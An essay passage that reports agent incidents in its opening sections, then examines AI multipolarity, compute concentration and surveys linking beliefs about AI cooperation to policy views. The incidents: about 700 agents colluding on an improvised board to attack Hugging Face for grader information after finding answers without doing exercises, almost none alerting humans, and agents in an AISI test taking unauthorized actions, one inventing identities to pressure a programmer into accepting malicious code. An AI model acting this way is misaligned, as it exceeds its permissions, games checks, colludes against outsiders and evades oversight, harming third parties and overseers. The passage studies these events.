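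OpenAI gave each agent a hacking exercise and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack.

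The board began when an agent stuck on one of the test's impossible exercises left a message asking for help where others could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 exercises. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

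The agents had soon worked out the answers without doing the exercises. But they had read that a grader would check how they got each answer, and they expected it to disqualify them for cheating. Many hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the grader worked. METR had an AI classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack when it was growing fastest. The AI labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and only 21 as mentioning helping other agents or the group. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

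The agents didn't need the attack to pass the test. OpenAI's version didn't check how they got their answers, so they could have submitted the ones they already had.

The agents were often considerate of one another. They divided up the work, shared discoveries, and passed on their notes when they were about to run out of time. They gave shared files an "owner" and let other agents veto risky changes. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate with a spare copy looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that anyone could object, and only then replaced the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

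Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the rest. One promised to do this, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, and it apparently decided to go ahead. METR noticed no free riding, which was common in several of the laboratory games.

The agents showed much less respect for Hugging Face's property. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Another hesitated until a peer posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as permission, although only Hugging Face could have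 given that.

A few agents refused to take part, and the others kept some scruples. When one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset through a hacked account, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it. But METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. A safety plan that relied on AIs to report one another would have failed here. However, nobody had offered these agents a reward for reporting, and some that considered it saw no easy way to do it.

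The July agents' behavior is therefore mixed evidence for the optimists' prediction. The agents cooperated readily and even developed rules about ownership and consent within days, but they did not extend those rules to outsiders.

### Why cooperation came easily

Twelve hundred agents sounds like a large society, but METR estimates that about 95 percent of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model. Nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ecologists and economists often measure diversity by squaring each group's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Here that gives

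1 / (0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.1,

so the population was barely more diverse than one made up entirely of copies of a single model. Perrault and Wilder's experiment suggests why this matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous to AIs described as versions of itself or as having similar goals.

The agents also had little to compete over. Each had its own exercise, so one agent's success did not hurt the others, and a general way to fool the grader would have helped them all. Cooperating under these conditions is much easier than dividing land, energy or computer chips.

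Even the volunteers who sacrificed their own chance of passing often gave up little, because many thought the grader would disqualify them anyway. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it gives up its own chance, the group gains 3 expected passes and loses only 0.02. Agents with more to lose could be less generous. The agent that first suggested one type of experiment planned an ambitious version of its own, then decided the risk to its task was too high and canceled it minutes before submitting.

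Agents rarely made explicit trades and mostly gave help without asking for anything in return, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AIs would learn to cooperate by trading, as Millidge expects. They had no wages or property to protect, and most ran for a few days at most. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main organizers of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Agents that can stop this suddenly have little reason to build a reputation that lasts for years.

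Training may explain much of the agents' teamwork. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool. It later found that, even without that tool, agents had occasionally improvised other channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. In early July, OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the system that housed it. Scientific American reported that agents then re-created the board by another method. The model behind most of the attack had trained while agents were using the earlier board, so a habit of cooperating that developed there apparently persisted after the board was erased.

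Influence on the board was also unequal. One agent with an unusually large budget became a major organizer and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Of the 30 agents that METR sampled, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. No one had elected this agent. Other agents later led the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' willingness to take directions helped them finish large projects, but it would also have made them easier to misuse.

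Two further points limit what can be concluded from the incident. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR warns that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or described their behavior too charitably. OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. The models' tendency to break into other systems during the test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Their developer could therefore greatly reduce the agents' disregard for outsiders.

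There is slight evidence of similar behavior in another company's model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. One agent publicly offered to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left for them. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code.

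Here too, agents helped one another while mistreating people outside the group. But AISI stresses that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions, with safeguards switched off. It is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were affecting the real world. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have been lumping together incidents that involved different failures.

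### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents could post, comment, vote and form communities, opened on January 28, 2026. It is a poor test of how agents behave when they have no common task, because people controlled an unknown share of the accounts.

*The Lobster Tank*, an analysis of 23 days of activity, counted 41,068 accounts and 199,879 posts. It warns that there is generally no way to tell whether an account belongs to an independent AI, a person running a script or a person typing. A 44-hour shutdown reset the accounts' access, and people seemed to be steering 88 percent of the first accounts to return.

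The number of accounts on Moltbook was also unreliable. According to i-SCOOP's *A social network where humans aren’t allowed to post*, the site claimed 1.4 million agents, but the security researcher Gal Nagli showed he could register 500,000 accounts with a single agent. If anyone can create half a million new identities, a bad reputation is easy to escape, and votes mean very little. At one point, four accounts were producing 32 percent of the site's comments.

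Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* describes how Moltbook filled within hours with memes, cryptocurrency promotions and swarms of bots built to rig the voting. This resembles the pessimists' prediction that competition will crowd out everything else. However, much of this activity came from people who had instructed their agents to make money, so it shows how some people use cheap agents rather than how agents would behave on their own.

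The agents formed few lasting relationships. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found little sustained conversation and suggested that much of the activity was a shallow imitation of how people behave online. It also allows that agents' social life might look very different from ours. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that technical coordination shaped the network more than conversation did. Friendly language appeared mainly when agents greeted one another or welcomed newcomers.

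The July agents on OpenAI's message board each sent about 60 messages and files in five days, while the average Moltbook account published about five posts in 23 days. Contact alone was apparently not enough to make agents cooperate. The July agents had a common problem and could save one another a lot of work, while most Moltbook accounts had no practical reason to remember each other.

A marketplace would be a better test of liberal norms, provided agents kept what they earned, remained in business for years and could sue or exclude cheaters. Researchers would also need to know who gave each agent its instructions. If an agent pays its debts only because its owner is legally responsible for them, its honesty reflects human law more than AI values.

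### How close are the leading developers?

Millidge's hopes depend on many AIs having roughly equal power, and several leading companies have models of similar ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many tests into a single scale. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

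In November, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, and soon afterward found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. The rankings differ slightly on other tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared models in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, and they called Google's new Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement.

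Close competition like this makes a lone winner less likely in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, because the leader's attack has to be ready before the rival's defense. If a defense takes six days, a leader two weeks ahead must be able to attack within 20 days, while a leader six months ahead has about 186 days.

The longer lag is realistic for some developers. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. People who use open-weight models can also pay for access to a leading company's model to protect themselves, but they would then depend on that company.

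Public scores can also hide the gap that matters most, because companies don't release all their models. OpenAI, for example, never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack. If one company had a much stronger unreleased model, its rivals might appear equally capable until it was too late for them to catch up.

For now, the competing powers are companies rather than AIs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also run on computers that people own and can switch off. So the current market shows that several companies can coexist while their AIs depend on people, but it doesn't show that several powerful AIs would remain in balance if they no longer depended on people.

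### Similar models, unequal power

Two developers with equally good models can have very different amounts of power, because the one with more compute can run more copies. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia, and its best chips use energy less efficiently.

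If both sites ran the same model equally efficiently, Colossus 2 could run about 14 copies for every one at Horinger. The July incident suggests how much this could matter, since METR thinks the agents together achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. The comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't measure the overall gap between the countries, but it shows that a small difference in test scores can coexist with a large difference in power.

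Control over computing power is also separate from control over models. SpaceX owns the largest data center but made neither of the two top-scoring models. A developer that rents its computers could lose most of its power if the owner refused to renew the contract. A chip manufacturer could harm several developers at once if it stopped supplying them.

Apparently separate developers can also be subject to the same government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with each other, but all three are American companies, so the US government could order them to merge, pause or work for its military. They might resist in court, and their rivalry would still make it harder for any one of them to abuse its position. But three companies under one government provide less protection against that government than three companies in different countries would.

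Downloadable models spread control more widely in one respect. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the news site The Record, the report says companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough for the work. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

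A company that has downloaded such a model can keep using it even if the Chinese developer goes bankrupt or changes its mind. The committee chairs regard this adoption as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. Anyone who worries about a single company or government controlling AI might see an advantage in the models being hard to remove.

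However, many users do not necessarily mean many independent AIs. Agents that different companies build on the same model may share its blind spots, which would make them poor checks on one another.

Choosing a different model would not always solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined a message board that copies of another OpenAI model had started, and models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions in AISI's test. Similar training methods may produce similar faults in models from companies that share no code.

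The number of developers that a single decision or mistake could affect is a more useful measure of how multipolar AI development is than the total number of developers. A chip manufacturer, a government or the maker of a popular open-weight model might each affect dozens. To be independent, developers would need different suppliers, governments and training methods, as well as enough computing power to resist the leader. On the available evidence, AI has several strong competitors but fewer independent centers of power.

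## Polls and published positions: does the belief go with the preference?

If belief in cooperative AI societies shapes people's views on policy, those who hold it should be more likely than others to favor decentralized development, and should worry less about extinction. The simplest test would be to ask the same people about all three. Several surveys have asked about one or two.

### A poll on multipolar worlds

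*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how far they agreed with seven statements, including "Multipolar worlds will compete away >90% of net value that would otherwise be preserved". Full agreement meant the statement was definitely true, and mild disagreement meant it was probably false.

Eight people commented on this statement. Max Clarke strongly agreed. Dawn Drescher chose the strongest possible agreement and still thought it too weak, because multipolar worlds might produce vast suffering as well as waste. Paolo Bova pointed to models of AI races in which competitors neglect safety even when they would bear much of the damage themselves. He thought advanced AIs might find ways to coordinate, but guessed they would do worse than governments.

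The doubters had different reasons. Ozzie Gooen thought that reasonable parties could have smart AIs negotiate for them, which is close to the optimists' belief. PipFoweraker objected that bad outcomes were possible but not inevitable. StanislavKrym didn't expect the world to stay multipolar and predicted something like Consensus-1, the AI that rival AIs design together in the AI Futures Project's story. Zoe L expected fierce competition at first, then either a dominant winner or more cooperation, so she averaged the two periods and slightly disagreed. The eighth commenter was unsure.

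A vote against the statement is therefore weak evidence that someone expects AIs to cooperate. Pessimists can also disagree with it, because it compares two outcomes. A person who expects a singleton to preserve 2 percent of the future's possible value, and a multipolar world to preserve 1 percent, should disagree, because competition would destroy only half of the value a singleton would preserve. None of the seven statements was about how many organizations should build AI.

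Another statement said that aligning AI with humans would avoid moral catastrophes for digital minds. Ariel Simnegar disagreed, expecting people to exploit useful digital minds with little regard for what those minds wanted. Anyone who shares this fear has a reason to value a human-led future less, and so see replacement by AIs as a smaller loss, whether or not the AIs would cooperate.

The pollsters work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AIs to care about all sentient beings. A second round of 15 polls drew 1,444 votes, about 96 per poll. In one poll, respondents rated how much they agreed that extra work on "s-risks" (risks of enormous suffering) was more important than extra work on existential risks. The average answer was −1.2 on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), according to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*.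 A separate panel of 14 researchers averaged +1.2, but CaML had chosen mostly people who already focused on s-risks.

People who prefer s-risk work may rank preventing extinction lower because they expect the future to be terrible. One commenter on CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* doubted that a future in which humanity survives would be better than nothing. Another comment described expanders trapped in competition as the most likely source of mass suffering. This reasoning is almost the reverse of Barnett's, but it can lead to the same ranking.

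### What experts have answered

In February 2026, organizers surveyed people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 agreed to let them publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, but on average the group leaned very slightly toward spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

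That slight lean came almost entirely from people who expected powerful AI to arrive later, so it may not reflect trust in AIs. The survey covered risk, timing and how to divide resources, but had no question about whether AIs would cooperate or whether many organizations should develop them. One respondent said they would not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many human values.

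A much larger survey reached researchers outside this community. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3 percent finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited.

Most of these researchers wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and most thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. These are the survey's closest measures of support for decentralization. But O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define "open source", and they report no question about how AIs would treat one another. A researcher might favor open models just because they make experiments easier to repeat.

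When asked what worried them most about AI, 3.4 percent of those who answered mentioned existential risk and 3.9 percent mentioned the concentration of power. Some of the rest may still have thought extinction fairly likely but worried more about something else. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities instead. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

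Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a link between beliefs about AI and a policy preference. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Respondents who wanted AI that outperforms the best human scientists to be built soon tended to agree that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale. Those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8.

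This preference was about when to build AI, not how many organizations should build it. For example, a government that wanted AI as fast as possible might put all its money into one project. None of Field's nine statements concerned cooperation between AIs either.

One of them did bear on the value of an AI civilization. Safety researchers were the most likely to agree that AIs might have welfare that people should care about, averaging 4.29, compared with 3.21 for people in industry. They were also the least likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, averaging 1.57, compared with 3.57 for industry. Safety researchers made up only about 9 percent of the sample, but their answers show that a person can take AI welfare seriously and still worry about catastrophe.

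### Questions that come closer

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked the same people about strategy and perceived risk. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people with knowledge of AI governance, and 107 (47 percent) responded. The survey asked for each person's "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI with good long-term results. It also asked about 53 narrower goals, the chance of an existential catastrophe and when such AI would arrive. Answers like these can show whether people who see more risk prefer different plans. To test whether belief in cooperative AI societies also affects people's preferences, researchers would have to add a question about how AIs would treat one another.

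In the Millennium Project's *AGI Governance Phase 2 draft* (2024), expert participants considered an AGI that no one owned, arising from the interactions of many developers, and described the global governance model they thought would work. But such an AGI could arise even if the developers' AIs fought constantly, so this draft also leaves out whether participants believed that AIs would cooperate.

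An older survey suggests that believing AIs will cooperate may make people less likely to expect many separate AIs. For Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, 32 AI researchers described how they expected AI to develop. In about 58 percent of the answers, they predicted that AIs would remain separate, in 21 percent that they would unite, and in 21 percent neither or both. The most common reason for expecting separate AIs was competition. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, thought AIs would stay fragmented because coordination is very hard. Some who predicted unity thought AIs would merge because they would all benefit from sharing data or resources.

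Some people in this group expected many AIs because they doubted that AIs could cooperate well. The question was about what would happen rather than what should happen, but the answers show why a survey needs separate questions about cooperation and the number of AIs.

### What writers have said

Published work gives a fuller picture of individual views. A dash in the table means that the writer has not taken a clear position in the works discussed so far, not that the answer is "no". Forethought has two rows because its essays discuss two different central projects. It tentatively opposed merging Western AI projects into one, but in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* it tentatively preferred a single international project to the feasible alternatives.

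| | Expects cooperative AIs | Prefers decentralization | Ranks AI extinction risk lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Yes | Yes | — |
| Millidge | Under certain conditions | — | — |
| Barnett | If AIs have legal rights | — | Yes, for the long-run future |
| Goldstein and Salib | Under liberal institutions | Oppose rule by a small group | — |
| Duettmann | With the right tools | Undecided | — |
| Cotton-Barratt | — | Yes | — |
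| *The Polarity Problem* | — | Many AIs, but unsure about more developers | — |
| Forethought on a Western project | — | Yes, tentatively | — |
| Forethought on an international project | — | No, tentatively | — |
| Assadi | Unsure | Prefers coordination to world government | — |
| Hendrycks | Perhaps with each other, but not with people | — | — |
| Alexander | No | Hoped for one superintelligence | — |
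| MacAskill | — | — | About equal to improving the future |

Sutton and Alexander fit the expected pattern on the first two questions, though they give opposite answers. No one in the table has clearly stated all three views. Sutton comes closest because he also accepts that AIs may succeed us, but someone can accept that and still want to prevent AIs from killing anyone.

Most of the others hold only one of these views. Cotton-Barratt wants several AI projects regardless of what AIs turn out to be like. Millidge has the most developed theory of how AIs might come to cooperate, but he doesn't use it to argue for decentralized development. MacAskill gives work on better futures about the same priority as preventing extinction, but he expects almost nothing good from a takeover by misaligned AI. Goldstein hopes that liberal institutions can support cooperation, but he considers war between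 AIs and humanity a serious danger.

Hendrycks fears selfish AIs but doesn't call for a single project. These cases show that someone can hold one of the three views without the others. They can't show how often that happens, because people who write about a subject at length have unusual views and unusual reasons for them. Even if the views are only weakly linked among a dozen writers, they could be strongly linked among thousands of engineers or officials.

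### Which comes first?

Suppose a survey found that people who expect cooperative AIs also favor decentralization. The belief might have led them to favor decentralization. But people who already disliked central control might have adopted the belief because it made their preferred policy look safer. Or something else, such as distrust of government, might have caused both.

An invented example shows how distrust alone could create the pattern. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom distrust central authority.

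| | Expect cooperative AIs | Favor decentralization |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 who distrust authority | 60% | 80% |
| 500 who trust authority | 20% | 30% |

Suppose that within each half, the belief makes no difference to the preference. Of the 400 believers, 300 in the first half and 100 in the second, 240 + 30 = 270 favor decentralization, or 67.5 percent. Of the 600 nonbelievers, 160 + 120 = 280 favor it, or about 47 percent. A survey that didn't measure distrust would show a gap of about 21 percentage points, and readers might wrongly conclude that the belief caused it.

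Sutton's reasoning could fit any of these explanations. His comparison of AI safety rules to tariffs suggests his view of AI is part of a broader dislike of central control. That dislike may have come first, or he may have reached both views from the same general theory of how intelligent beings cooperate.

Public surveys give some evidence that political views are linked to attitudes toward AI. According to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people further to the right were less likely to want governments to regulate AIs that might have experiences. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that seeing AI as a risk was more closely tied to ideology and emotion than seeing it as an opportunity was.

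Researchers can partly allow for this by comparing people with similar politics. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does this when testing whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced AI. But such a comparison would not show whether a person's beliefs came before their preferences. Two people with the same income who vote the same way may still differ because one chose a policy first and looked for reasons afterward.

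### A survey that could tell

In a better survey, respondents would estimate separately how likely it is that AIs would mostly keep agreements with one another, that they would adopt liberal rules, that those rules would protect people, and that the resulting society would be valuable. They would also say how many organizations should build the most advanced AI and, if there were only one project, who should control it, since someone might accept an international project but not an American one.

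The survey should also ask about different kinds of extinction. If people worry little about extinction because they expect AIs to build a valuable society, they should care less about preventing replacement by AIs than about preventing an asteroid impact that would leave the Earth empty. If they care equally little about both, they probably have another reason, such as a low opinion of the future or a strong focus on people alive today.

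To find the direction of influence, researchers could randomly give people one of three short texts. The first would present evidence that AIs cooperate, without mentioning governments or companies. The second would describe abuses by powerful institutions, without mentioning AI. The third would be about something unrelated. The researchers would then compare the first two groups with the third.

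| If this is true | The text on AI cooperation changes | The text on abuses of power changes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief drives preference | Both belief and preference | Preference only |
| Preference drives belief | Belief only | Both preference and belief |
| Neither drives the other | Belief only | Preference only |

The most informative result would be if people changed their beliefs about AIs after reading only about human institutions. This would suggest that they were adjusting their beliefs to suit a policy they already preferred. But reading about institutions might also make some people more distrustful of everyone, including AIs, so the researchers would also have to measure general trust. Half the participants could read a version with the opposite message, to check whether good and bad news had equal effects.

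Changing expert opinion in this way may be difficult. Field randomly gave his participants one of four readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no significant difference in how their views changed. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a simple comparison needs about

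*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people in each. With 22 people per group, *d* is about 0.85, which is roughly one full point on Field's five-point scale. Few people change their minds that much after reading a short article. He also asked the same questions before and after, which makes smaller changes easier to detect, but his result still can't rule out a modest effect.

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 392 people per group, or nearly 1,200 for three groups. At the completion rate in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, that would mean inviting about 22,000 researchers.

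Recruiting people at public events would be cheaper, but it would be harder to learn much from them. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave identical surveys before and after a Harvard event about a book on AI extinction risk, and matched the answers of 89 people. Surveys like this can show whether opinions changed during an evening. But people choose to attend, and they hear many arguments at once, so it would be hard to tell which argument changed their minds. A second survey a few months later would show whether the change had lasted, and whether people who had changed their minds about AIs later changed their minds about policy too.
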